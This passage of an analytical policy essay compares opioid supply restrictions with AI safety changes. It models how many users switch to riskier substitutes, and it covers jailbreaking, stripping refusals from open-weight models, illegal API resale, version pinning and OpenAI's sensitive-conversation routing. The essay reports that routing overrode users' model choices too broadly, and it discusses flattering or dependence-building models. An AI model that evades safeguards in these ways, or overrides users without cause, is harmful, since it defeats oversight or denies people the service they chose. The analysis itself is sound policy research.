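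The survey comparison is also limited because the new tablet may have affected both groups. If demand from former OxyContin users drew more dealers into an area, heroin would have become easier to find for people who misused other painkillers too. The new tablet could also have changed the price of other pills. Wolff and colleagues' method subtracts whatever happened to the comparison group, so it would miss any harm that spread to everyone. A comparison of states captures more of that harm because it counts all the deaths in a state.

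Comparing states has a serious weakness of its own, because nobody knows what the people who died had been taking before. A state with a lot of OxyContin misuse in 2008 and many heroin deaths in 2013 may have had two unrelated problems. Researchers can rule out particular explanations, as Alpert and colleagues did with heroin prices and prescription databases, but never all of them.

The studies make it likely that the new tablet reduced misuse of OxyContin and contributed to the early rise in heroin deaths. Those deaths began rising sharply a month after the change, and rose most in the states with the most OxyContin misuse, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The survey gives good reason to doubt that the new tablet led large numbers of people to try heroin for the first time. A smaller number of heavy users taking much more heroin would fit both the survey and the data on deaths.

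### Florida's pill mills

Authorities can also leave a medicine as it is and try to stop its diversion. Friends and relatives pass on spare pills, and some doctors prescribe far too freely. *Opioids and Chronic Pain* cites a 2007 study of 27,816 people entering addiction treatment. Of those who had used OxyContin, 78% said nobody had prescribed it to them for a medical reason.

The most notorious suppliers were Florida's "pill mills", clinics where a customer could see a doctor, get a prescription and leave with the drugs. Florida had more than 900 pain clinics by 2010. The state received a quarter of the oxycodone shipped in the United States in 2009, though it had about 6% of the population. Of the 100 doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone from their offices in 2010, 98 worked in Florida. Many customers drove down from states such as Ohio and Kentucky, and some took pills home to sell.

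State and federal authorities began to act in 2009, and the last parts of Florida's new law took effect in October 2011. Several studies found that opioid-related harm in Florida then declined. But people from other states had also relied on the clinics, so Evans and colleagues checked whether heroin deaths had risen in those states. They identified the states from hospital records showing where people treated for opioid problems in Florida had come from.

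Between August 2010 and the end of 2014, the heroin death rate grew 4.5-fold in the states that had depended on Florida's clinics and 3.5-fold in the others. The trend shifted in August 2010, when Purdue changed its tablet, in the states with little connection to Florida, while the sharpest shift in the states that had relied on the clinics came in October 2011, when the new law was fully in force.

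The crackdown therefore probably pushed some people towards heroin, though the evidence is weaker than for OxyContin. When Evans and colleagues compared only states with plenty of oxycodone and heroin, the additional rise in heroin deaths in the states linked to Florida could have been due to chance (p = 0.156). They estimate that the crackdown explains at most a quarter of the increase in heroin deaths in the states the clinics had supplied.

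Other restrictions had similarly mixed results. Lee, Zhao and colleagues examined state drug policies in *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* (2021), using death records and the insurance claims of 23 million people. The policies were associated with less misuse of prescription opioids and fewer deaths from them, but more deaths from illegal drugs. States may have adopted stricter policies because their problems were already getting worse, so some of that increase might have happened anyway.

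Florida still had good reason to close the clinics. They were creating new addictions as well as supplying existing ones, and each year of delay would have put more people at risk. But closing them did not treat the customers who were already dependent and who still needed opioids immediately.

### Safer substitutes

Doctors can offer such people methadone or buprenorphine, long-acting opioids that reduce cravings and prevent withdrawal, so a patient can stop using heroin or crushed pills without becoming ill. Graham and colleagues recommend that governments and drug companies plan for users switching to other drugs before they introduce a harder-to-misuse tablet, and steer people towards these two medicines. Alpert and colleagues suggest that treating addiction may work better than restricting one drug at a time. Even Wolff and colleagues, who found no increase in heroin use, note that too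 few people receive this treatment.

Methadone and buprenorphine can also be diverted, and both can be dangerous, especially to someone who is not used to opioids. The harm depends on who takes the drug and what they would have taken instead. People who buy buprenorphine without a prescription often do so to hold off withdrawal or try to stay off heroin. For them, a diverted tablet of known strength is probably much safer than a bag of heroin that may contain fentanyl. If the authorities cut off that supply without making prescriptions easier to get, they could repeat the mistake of 2010. For a teenager who has never taken an opioid, the same tablet adds risk because it doesn't replace a more dangerous drug.

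The OxyContin change was a missed opportunity to warn clinics in advance. Purdue and the FDA knew by April 2010 that a new tablet was coming, and that people who crushed the old one would soon need something else. A few months' warning could have given clinics time to prepare for more patients. It could also have let some users stockpile the old tablets, which may be a reason to tell doctors and treatment services before telling the public.

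## When tightening a model lowers total harm and when it backfires

Whether the new OxyContin tablet saved lives depended mainly on how many people switched to another drug and how much more dangerous that drug was. The same two factors largely determine whether a safety change to an AI model reduces total harm.

### The break-even share

Suppose each user of a model suffers or causes a certain amount of harm in a year. On average this is h_o on the old version, h_n on the new version and h_s on whatever people use as a substitute. After a safety change, a share s of users switch to the substitute and a share q quit altogether, which brings their harm to zero. Everyone else accepts the new version. Average harm is now (1 − s − q)h_n + s·h_s, and the change has helped if this is less than h_o. The break-even share is the proportion of users who can switch before the benefit disappears:

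s* = (h_o − (1 − q)h_n) / (h_s − h_n)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that harm per user is 10 units on the old version, 4 on the new one and 25 on the substitute. If nobody quits, total harm stays the same when 6/21 of users, or about 29%, switch to the substitute. If a fifth of users quit, this break-even share rises only to about 32%, because most of those who quit would otherwise have used the new version, which does little harm.

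The danger of the substitute matters much more. With the other numbers unchanged and nobody quitting, the break-even share varies as follows:

| Harm per user on the substitute (invented) | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| 12 | 75% |
| 25 | 29% |
| 50 | 13% |
| 100 | 6% |

If the substitute is no more harmful than the old version, tightening the model at worst leaves total harm unchanged, even if everyone switches. Jailbreaking the new model to get the old behaviour back is roughly this kind of substitute.

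The formula uses the average user's harm for the people who switch, but they often aren't average. Suppose a tenth of users account for 55 units of harm each on the old version and the rest account for 5, so the average is still 10. As before, the new version cuts each user's harm by 60%, and the substitute raises it to two and a half times its old level. If only the heavy users switch, the benefit disappears once about 5% of all users have left, a loss small enough that the developer might think the launch had gone well.

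The error can also go in the opposite direction. If most of the users who leave are honest biologists whose harmless requests the model refused, a large s may cost the developer money while adding almost no harm.

### People who never start

A safety change also affects people who have not yet used the product. Some will start with the new version and never want another, while others will never try the product because the feature that would have attracted them is gone.

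Tightening a model can raise harm at first and still lower it later, because it also affects people who would have started using the old version. Suppose there are 1,000 existing users, with the same invented harms as before, and 40% of them switch, well above the break-even share. Annual harm rises from 10,000 units to 12,400. Suppose also that, from the second year on, 200 more people would have taken up the old version each year. After the change, half of them never start and half use the new version, so each year's intake causes 400 units of harm a year instead of 2,000.

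| Year | Extra harm among existing users | Harm avoided among newcomers | Net change that year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | 0 | +2,400 | +2,400 |
| 2 | 2,400 | 1,600 | +800 | +3,200 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 3,200 | −800 | +2,400 |
| 4 | 2,400 | 4,800 | −2,400 | 0 |

This change does more good than harm from the third year and has made up for the early damage by the end of the fourth, so anyone who studied only the first two years would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

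A change that lowers harm at first can also raise it later. If only 20% of existing users switch, annual harm falls to 8,200 units, but that benefit disappears if harm on the substitute later rises from 25 to more than 34. Something like this seems to have happened when fentanyl entered the heroin supply, and the expected fall in new addiction did not appear either. A developer that justifies a safety change by its effect on future users should therefore check whether those users stay away from the substitute.

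### Italy's ChatGPT ban

The closest evidence for s comes from bans and age checks on digital products, including Italy's ban on ChatGPT. The country's data protection authority blocked the service on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used daily data from 25 EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban.

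Users rushed to get around the restriction. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52.2 percentage points higher than expected on the first working day and 20.6 points higher on average that week. The number of people using Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, through its unlisted entry points rose by about 9.4%. Ordinary Tor use did not change significantly.

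These figures do not give a value for s. Google reports searches on a relative scale, so a rise of 52 points does not mean that half of Italy's ChatGPT users were looking for a VPN. Some people who searched may also have given up.

Kreitmeir and Raschky studied the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. The researchers think these programmers lost time finding a way around the ban and then went back to using ChatGPT. But they found no such effect among programmers who listed no organisation, or in the overall activity of either group.

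The programmers could also have switched to a legal alternative. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that rival chatbots and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, still worked in Italy. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates a much smaller initial fall in productivity, of 8.7%, and says that people who evaded the ban may have made its effect look weaker than it was.

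Anyone who got back to ChatGPT was using the same product as before, so for them h_s was about equal to h_o. The ban also blocked all of ChatGPT's functions, whereas a new refusal or filter leaves most of a product intact and would probably drive away a smaller share of users.

### Age checks on pornography sites

Since January 2023, Louisiana and many other US states have required sites with a substantial amount of pornography to verify visitors' ages. Pornhub complied in Louisiana and blocked visitors from almost all the other states that passed such laws. XVideos, its largest rival, is based in the Czech Republic and ignored the laws.

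In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), Lang, Listyg and colleagues used Google searches to see where people went. They compared searches in each state that had an age-verification law with an estimate of what those searches would have been without it, based on states that had no such law. They registered their predictions in advance.

| Search term | Change over the three months after the law |
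|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% |
| XVideos | +48.1% |
| VPN | +23.6% |
| "porn" | +4.3% |

The study put each search term on its own scale, so the size of XVideos' gain relative to Pornhub's loss is unknown. The gain would equal 94% of the loss if both sites had started with the same number of searches, but 47% if XVideos had started with half as many. The percentages therefore don't show that nearly everyone who left Pornhub went to XVideos.

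The published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), concludes that total consumption probably fell. That is plausible, though the small rise in searches for "porn" suggests otherwise, unless it came from people looking for a replacement site. Searches track visits reasonably well, with correlations of 0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for XVideos, but they don't show anyone's age. The laws might have kept many children away while adults moved to XVideos, or kept many adults away while children moved there.

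Searches for Pornhub also fell sharply in Louisiana, where visitors could prove their age without revealing their identity. Even a fairly private check can apparently put off many people, so AI companies that plan to verify adults may deter some of them too.

The Phoenix Center, a think tank critical of the laws, doubts that they keep minors out, because minors are often good at using VPNs. It adds that some VPNs, especially free ones, carry serious privacy and security risks. A user who gets around the laws this way can therefore end up worse off than before, even on the same site.

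Three months may be too short to tell who has switched for good. Lang and colleagues mention that when a US law threatened TikTok, more than three million people moved to alternatives such as the Chinese app Xiaohongshu within two days, but stayed only briefly.

### Communities that left Reddit

Reddit's restrictions provide better evidence on how many people moved. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) studied two communities that set up their own websites. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who blamed their looks for their lack of a partner, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. The researchers collected more than 6 million posts by 138,000 users from the 120 days before and after each restriction.

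Their counts give a rough range for s. Of the 80,002 people who had posted in r/The_Donald, 8,651, or about 11%, reappeared on the new site under the same username. Some members must have changed their names, so the true share was probably higher. The new site had 38,510 posters, so if all of them had come from r/The_Donald, the share would be 48%. For r/Incels, the same calculation gives a range of about 2% to 13%. All these figures leave out people who only read the posts, and they count people who posted once on Reddit and would have left anyway.

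Preparation may partly explain the difference between the two communities. Moderators of r/The_Donald had built a backup site in 2019 and advertised it on Reddit for months, whereas a leading member of r/Incels created the new site only when the ban came. People are probably more likely to switch if a substitute is ready and they already know about it.

Activity fell in both communities. The percentages below express the drop at the time of the move as a share of average activity before it. Two of the r/Incels figures exceed 100% because the forum had been growing and its activity was well above that average when Reddit banned it.

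| Daily measure | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | −55% | −73% |
| Active users | −65% | −116% |
| Newcomers | −30% | −150% |

Among the people who remained in the communities after the move, posts per user were 31% higher in one community and 123% higher in the other, mostly because the keenest members were the ones who moved. The people whom Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could identify on both sites typically posted less after the move than before.

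However, r/The_Donald became nastier. Among posts about its favourite targets, such as Democrats, the share that an automated tool rated as toxic rose by 42%. If those posts declined at the same rate as all the others, the number of toxic ones still fell by about a third (0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64). Toxicity among the Incels did not change significantly. By this measure total harm fell in both cases, but a count of toxic posts would miss the danger if a smaller, angrier group were more likely to produce someone violent.

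The fall in newcomers is the best digital evidence that a restriction can stop people from starting. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) reviews earlier research that found a similar effect from quarantines, in which Reddit hides a community from search results and warns visitors before they enter. Quarantines greatly reduced recruitment but did little to change how existing members behaved. A developer could try keeping a risky older model for existing users but no longer offering it to new ones, as Luka did with Replika.

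### Limits on AI users

Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI, where people chat with characters created by other users, announced in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats by 25 November. Until then, they would have a daily limit that started at two hours and gradually shrank. This restriction was well suited to this kind of study because researchers could have followed these teenagers to see who quit, who claimed to be an adult and who moved to another app.

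No published study appears to have followed AI users after a restriction and measured whether they came to more or less harm. Dataconomy (2025) reported that use by under-18s had already fallen noticeably after earlier safeguards, such as content filters and tools for parents. It did not report where those users went, and some may have given a false age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes Character.AI's age enforcement as weak and gives anecdotal evidence that young people were still getting in. A teenager who poses as an adult also loses any protections meant for teenagers, so for that user h_s could be higher than h_o.

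The formula also assumes that quitting is harmless, which may be wrong for people the product was helping. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on companion chatbots, describes users who lost a way of coping because of an age limit. They asked for alternatives and time to adjust. Some also wanted stronger protection from sexual content, and one described a chatbot that continued a sexual role play after the user had said they were underage.

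The calculation should include any harm that quitting does to users. If a fifth of users in the first invented example quit and each suffers 6 units of harm from the loss, the break-even share is about 27%, lower than if nobody had quit. Notice periods and good alternatives can therefore affect whether a safety change lowers total harm, as well as how kind it is.

Character.AI may soon provide a larger test. In *An Update on Character.ai* (12 October 2026), the company announced that it had filed for bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer. The platform was still running, but the company will close it if it gets no suitable offer. All its users would then have to quit or switch, and researchers who began interviewing them before the closure could compare their lives before and after.

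Staff also get around AI restrictions at work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey counted organisations, so the share of employees involved could be small or large. Gomes argues that restricting AI without offering a supervised alternative pushes use to places where nobody can monitor it, and that subsidising access to a monitored service would keep more of that use under supervision. Gomes argues from examples and does not estimate how much harm either policy would cause.

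### How a weak rule can reduce safety

A safety rule can backfire even if no user switches models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show that a badly placed rule can lead developers to invest less in safety, which makes the new product itself more harmful than the old one.

In their model, one company builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator first announces its minimum standards. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue, the general developer invests in safety, and the specialist decides how much more safety to add.

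The simplest version, in which safety is the product's only quality, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each unit of the product's safety earns 8 in revenue, which the two companies split equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 2 units, because any more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product then has 4 units of safety, and each company makes a profit of 12.

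Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 3.5 but sets no standard for the general model. The general developer can choose to add no safety, because the specialist must then supply all 3.5 itself to sell the product. The developer's profit rises to 14. The specialist's falls to 1.75, which is still better than leaving the market, and the product's safety falls from 4 to 3.5.

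A rule below 3 would have changed nothing in this example, and one slightly above 4 would have raised safety. The rules that backfire are a little weaker than what the companies would have done anyway. The regulator could also set a standard for both companies. If it required 2.1 from the general model and 4.2 from the finished product, safety would rise to 4.2 and each company would earn about 12.4, because each could rely on the other to meet its standard.

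Laufer and colleagues find that rules on the specialist alone can backfire in a wide range of settings, as long as the general developer would have invested something without regulation and the specialist would have made a profit. They assume that penalties are strict enough for everyone to comply, and that a single number can represent safety. Real developers also worry about lawsuits and their reputations, so few would cut their investment to zero. But the risk still matters for companion apps that run on another company's model. If the law made only the app's maker responsible for protecting users, the model's developer would have less reason to train good safeguards into the model.

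### Safeguards that users can remove

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models when it is still useful to train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, even though a skilled user can remove the refusals. It divides users into three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals; opportunists, who misuse whatever is easy to get; and defenders, who use AI to protect systems.

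Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can always remove the safeguards, so any benefit has to come from deterring opportunists. Safeguards also hinder defenders. They are worthwhile if the misuse they deter, plus any reduction in irreversible harm, outweighs the defensive work and other benefits lost. In Commey's illustrative baseline, safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13% less effective, and releasing a model with them is clearly better than releasing it without. Where there is very little opportunistic misuse to deter, releasing the model without safeguards can be better.

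In the break-even formula, removable safeguards keep s down among people who would not go to much trouble to misuse a model, so a safeguard can reduce total harm even if it fails against every expert.

Commey's model also shows when withholding an AI model's weights is useful. Adversaries and defenders who cannot get the weights look for a substitute, and whichever group finds one sooner has access for longer. In the baseline, adversaries take about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43, so withholding the weights delays defenders more. In another example, defenders take eight months on average and adversaries five years. Releasing the weights would then add about 3.7 times as much to adversaries' expected capability a year later as to defenders'.

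Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for selected defenders followed by a general release in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not the chances that each policy is right. Permanently controlled access came out best in 32.3% of combinations when Commey widened the range of assumptions, and in 7.7% when he narrowed it.

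The model also assumes that each group finds substitutes independently and at a constant rate. That is doubtful, because a single release by a rival company could give both attackers and defenders a substitute on the same day.

### Where opioids are a poor guide

Losing a chatbot doesn't cause physical withdrawal, so a disappointed ChatGPT user can wait, get used to the new model or lose interest. This should make s lower and q higher for AI than for opioids. People who depend emotionally on an AI companion may be an exception, but those who want one particular model may find nothing worth switching to.

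Heroin was also an unusually deadly substitute. Someone who leaves ChatGPT for another big company's chatbot probably faces similar risks there, so for most users h_s should be closer to h_o than it was with opioids. A companion app without any crisis safeguards could be much worse, but there is little evidence on how much.

Supply also differs. Scarce heroin seems to have limited the damage in some places, but model weights aren't scarce anywhere. Copying them doesn't reduce the supply, and developers can't recall the copies. This availability raises s. It also weakens the hope that newcomers will never start, because one expert who removes a model's refusals can supply everyone who comes later. The effect is smaller for people who only use phone apps and wouldn't know how to run a model themselves.

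Easy copying has a less certain effect on h_s. Users can get an uncensored model without going through a chain of dealers who might adulterate it. But open-weight models keep getting more capable, which makes them more useful to attackers and raises h_s when the harm falls on other people.

Opioids mostly harm the person who takes them, so it makes some sense to count how many people switch. That count can be useless when a few capable users do most of the harm to others. If a model has a million users and 100 attackers cause all the damage, s is only 0.01% when every attacker switches after a safety change and nobody else does. Total harm then falls by 60% if the substitute is 60% less useful to the attackers, or rises by 10% if it is 10% more useful. A developer worried about determined attackers should assume that nearly all of them will switch, and test how much the best available substitute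 would help them.

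## Version pinning and leakage of access

A safety change can also fail to reach people who never chose to avoid it. If the maker of a companion app pinned a 2024 model, everyone who uses the app still talks to that model, and few of them will know.

### What happens when a customer pins a model

Every API request contains the name of a model, and the AI developer's servers pass the customer's instructions and the user's message to the matching weights. A dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20 always leads to the same weights, but the weights behind an alias may change.

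OpenAI trained its later models to discourage emotional reliance and released them as new weights under new names. An app pinned to the November 2024 snapshot kept requesting the old name, so its users got none of the improvement. They will get it only when the app's maker changes the name in its code or OpenAI retires the snapshot.

Pinning a version also keeps out bad updates. The over-agreeable April 2025 version of GPT-4o could not reach customers who had pinned the November snapshot, but customers who used chatgpt-4o-latest, the alias for the version in ChatGPT, probably got it automatically.

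In OpenAI's tests on deliberately hard cases, the GPT-5 in ChatGPT went from meeting the company's standard on emotional reliance half the time to meeting it almost always in the seven weeks to 3 October 2025, without a change of name. OpenAI did not run these tests on the dated copies it sells through the API, but an app fixed to the August version would have continued to fail half of these cases.

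In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models answered some of the same questions very differently. OpenAI shut down the last of those versions on 23 October 2026, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison.

### Why customers want a fixed model

Most customers who pin a model want predictable software. A company that uses a model to answer its customers' questions will usually test it on a few hundred examples first, and those results are reliable only while the model stays the same. A pinned model's answers still vary because its output is partly random, but its average behaviour should be stable. OpenAI recommends that customers run typical requests on both the old and new models before switching, and compare the answers, speed and cost.

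An update that most readers would welcome can still break a program that relies on the model's old behavior. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026, in both ChatGPT and the API, that made replies easier to read, with fewer bullet points. A program that looked for bullet points in each reply might have stopped working.

Auditors and researchers also need fixed versions, because a finding that a model is safe for teenagers applies only to the version they tested. Keeman and Keeman ran their crisis scripts on the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, so anyone who doubts their results can rerun the scripts on it until OpenAI retires it in January. Wu sorted the campaign's posts with GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI will retire on the same day.

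Customers gave similar reasons in 2026 when OpenAI announced a large batch of API shutdowns. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, one complained that they still needed the older version of a speech model because the newer one did not follow instructions properly. Others had fine-tuned a model (trained it further on their own examples) and would lose that work because OpenAI retires fine-tuned copies along with the original. One said the shutdowns would push them towards Mistral, Chinese or open-source models.

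These are a few posts from annoyed users, none of whom asked for weaker safeguards. But a customer who keeps an old model because it is reliable also keeps its old trained safeguards. Pinning can therefore leave many people with a less safe model even though nobody involved wanted less safety.

### The GPT-4o versions that nobody can pin

According to Wu, OpenAI said on 27 March 2025 that the newest GPT-4o in ChatGPT was available to API customers as chatgpt-4o-latest, and that it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model, but it never released one. When the company removed the alias on 17 February 2026, four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, the public lost its last access to the later versions. The older November 2024 snapshot stayed available because it had its own dated name. The coalition that wants the March 2025 version is therefore asking for weights that no customer can access.

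OpenAI suggested that customers of chatgpt-4o-latest move to gpt-5.1-chat-latest, another alias. It then scheduled that alias to end on 23 July 2026, so customers who followed the advice had to move twice in about five months. The dated snapshot of GPT-5.1 will last until 1 April 2027. When OpenAI updated its current alias, chat-latest, in October, it recommended that customers use the GPT-6 models for finished products instead.

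OpenAI evidently does not retire its least safe models first. It shut down the oldest GPT-4o snapshot on 23 October 2026, but the other two remain available until January. It will shut down GPT-5-mini on 11 December, a month before them, although in Keeman and Keeman's test GPT-5-mini was much better than GPT-4o at noticing a crisis.

### When ChatGPT overrode the user's choice

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced a plan to route sensitive ChatGPT conversations to reasoning models because, in its tests, these models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

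By the end of the month, users had noticed that some of GPT-4o's replies no longer sounded like GPT-4o. In a statement Willison reposted, Nick Turley compared the new system to ChatGPT's existing practice of sending difficult questions to a reasoning model. But he described its scope as "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than the acute distress OpenAI had given as its example. According to The Decoder, one user's technical review found that harmless personal messages often triggered the switch, as did questions about the model's own persona, and other users got similar results. The router was probably too broad, though these tests can't establish how often it made mistakes.

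Some false alarms were inevitable, as with filters for malicious requests, because the messages OpenAI most wanted to catch are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that many paying users were furious. They could not turn off the routing and often could not tell when it had happened. One wrote that adults deserve to choose a model that suits their "risk tolerance", and called ChatGPT's menu of models "basically UI theater". QbitAI describes a new petition at the time that asked OpenAI to stop passing off another model as GPT-4o.

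Turley said that ChatGPT would identify the active model if a user asked. This was poor disclosure because a person who doesn't suspect a switch has no reason to ask. By October, according to the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, some replies carried a "Used GPT-5" note. In another thread, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user who kept seeing such labels objected that the switch changed the tone and depth of creative and emotional conversations. Labels address the complaint about secrecy, but users still don't get the model they chose.

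OpenAI had a good case for overriding the choice of someone in danger. Clinicians judged that the October version of GPT-5 gave far fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in conversations about self-harm. But OpenAI began routing conversations before it released that version, and its October results don't separately estimate the effect of routing. The case is weaker for users who were merely sad or had asked the model about its personality, because OpenAI was replacing a model they had paid to use and had no evidence that they would benefit.

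### What a pin still guarantees

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT several times under the same name, so it was never strictly a pinned model. Users could still reasonably expect some version of GPT-4o to answer when they selected it.

An API snapshot comes with a stronger guarantee, but it covers only the model's weights, which will not change. The developer can still tighten the filters around the model, so a program pinned to the snapshot may start to behave differently even though the weights are the same. If the developer also reserves the right to route requests to other models, the customer can't be sure that requests will reach the pinned model.

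Hidden routing would make a pin almost useless for testing. Suppose a researcher sends 1,000 messages from people in crisis to an old model that handles 60% of them well, and the developer quietly routes half to a newer model that handles 90% well. The researcher would record 75%, which describes neither model. They might conclude that the old model was fairly safe and recommend it for an app without routing.

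A visible safeguard does much less damage to a test. For certain GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI runs extra checks on some cybersecurity or biology requests made through the API or Codex, its coding tool. A user may see a message explaining that the checks will take time, with the option to retry on a faster but less capable model. The user knows what has happened and can decide whether to accept the substitute, and a researcher could count those requests separately.

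A person in distress might feel judged and stop talking if they saw a notice that the system had found their message worrying. This is an argument for discretion with that person, but not with API customers. The model's developer could list the model's name and any filter that acted in the technical record of each reply, which the app's maker would see and the person in distress would not. Compulsory safeguards and version pinning would then be largely compatible.

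### How access outlasts removal

OpenAI left the API unchanged when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so a customer could still build a public chat service on one of the model's dated snapshots. The same is possible with other models.

| Model | Left ChatGPT | Last dated snapshot leaves the API | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13 February 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 10 months |
| GPT-4o | 13 February 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 11 months |
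| GPT-5.1 | 11 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 | Nearly 13 months |

Nobody seems to have counted the people who followed GPT-4o to other services, but two pieces of evidence suggest that the number is small. When OpenAI announced in November 2025 that it would retire chatgpt-4o-latest, VentureBeat reported that API use of the model was already fairly low compared with the GPT-5.1 series. Very few posts in Wu's sample were mainly about alternatives of any kind, including the API. Neither source covers the months after February 2026, when people had the strongest reason to look elsewhere.

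The people who did move to other companies' apps may have ended up less protected. ChatGPT's routing, parental controls and break reminders are features of ChatGPT, not of the model, so another app has only the safeguards its maker adds, if any. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but left it available through other apps, which might have had fewer protections. Harm per user could well be higher among those who switched, though total harm may still have fallen if most people gave up GPT-4o instead.

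OpenAI could have reduced this risk by barring new companion apps from GPT-4o the same day it removed the model from ChatGPT. Businesses that had tested their software on the model would have kept their pinned versions, and the users most attached to it would have had fewer other apps where they could use it.

Access through resellers can end sooner than access through the developer. An answer on Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's help site, lists the retirement dates for GPT-4o on the company's cloud service. Access to the August 2024 snapshot ended on 31 March 2026 for standard deployments and on 1 October for other deployment types. Both dates are earlier than OpenAI's own.

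Large organisations often get more time with older models. Besides giving business and education customers seven extra weeks of GPT-4o in Custom GPTs, OpenAI lets enterprise and education workspaces turn on certain older models for a limited period while they adapt their work, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. OpenAI also says that some customers may be able to keep using a model after its API shutdown date by arranging "dedicated capacity", or computing power reserved for them. They have to ask the sales team, so this is mainly an option for customers with large budgets.

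Close relatives of a retired model can also remain available. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's voice mode used a different model from GPT-4o with a similar base model, and did not retire that model in February. QbitAI found that BlueBeba, the campaigner who proposed an archival release, had used "GPT-4o" for a live video conversation as late as October. BlueBeba was probably talking to one of these relatives, but still found the quick understanding that supporters say they miss.

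### Resold and stolen access

Criminals can buy access to AI models from unauthorized resellers. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. It attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to automated hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools offered no capability a typical attacker would lack, although they made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper.

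The NCSC's warning is good evidence that attackers buy resold access, but it does not show how many do. Attackers who can run an open-weight model do not need a reseller, and Martin's article does not separate them from attackers who use one.

Resale of access weakens developers' controls. If one account serves hundreds of buyers, the developer sees a single customer with unusual activity. It can ban the account, but the buyers can move to the seller's next one. The developer could block individual offenders if the seller attached an identifier to each buyer, but an illegal seller has no reason to do that.

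The seller may have opened the account under a false name or taken it over from an honest customer. Martin does not report which is more common. Using an API usually requires a key, a long secret code that works like a password, and the NCSC warns that AI tools can now find a forgotten key of any kind in minutes. If a stolen key belongs to an account with an AI company, the thief can use any model available to that account, and the victim may be both billed and banned. Accounts with approved access to less restricted models are presumably the most valuable to steal.

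Reselling access to a model is the closest AI equivalent to the diversion of medicines, except that a developer can cancel a stolen key even after it has been sold, as soon as it discovers the theft. Every request made with resold access still goes through the servers of the developer or a cloud company working with it, so when they retire a model, the buyers lose it too.

Attackers prefer the most capable model they can get, so resold access matters more for new safeguards against hacking than for an old model like GPT-4o.

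### Who should be able to pin, and for how long

A developer could limit version pinning to customers whose identity it has checked. This works best when the customer is also the user, as with a security team that needs a less restricted model. It works less well for a companion app, because the developer can verify the company but not the thousands of people who talk to its characters. The rule would also burden small firms that only want stable software, so it would be more useful if it applied only to models with a known safety problem.

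It is already normal for pinned model versions to expire. The last two GPT-4o snapshots will be more than two years old when OpenAI retires them, while the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 will be 16 months old. An expiry date limits how long people can go without a safety improvement and ends legitimate and resold access at the same time, but it protects nobody before then. OpenAI's rules allow it to retire a model early for safety reasons, but an early shutdown would break customers' software at short notice, so the company will probably hesitate to do so.

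Compulsory filters protect the users of every pinned app as soon as the developer turns them on. They are much better suited to harms visible in a single exchange, such as a request for malicious code or an explicit mention of suicide, than to flattery or growing dependence, where each reply may look harmless and the problem develops over weeks. A filter could detect more of this if it followed whole conversations over time, but the developer would then have to store and analyse some of people's most private messages.

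The best policy therefore depends on the harm. For a model that is good at hacking, a developer can combine strict filters for most customers with verified access for professionals. OpenAI also sets end dates for such models, such as 1 February 2027 for the preview version of its GPT-5.5 model for security work. For a model whose main danger is emotional dependence, an end date matters most, because filters will miss much of the harm and checking the identity of the app's maker will not prevent it.

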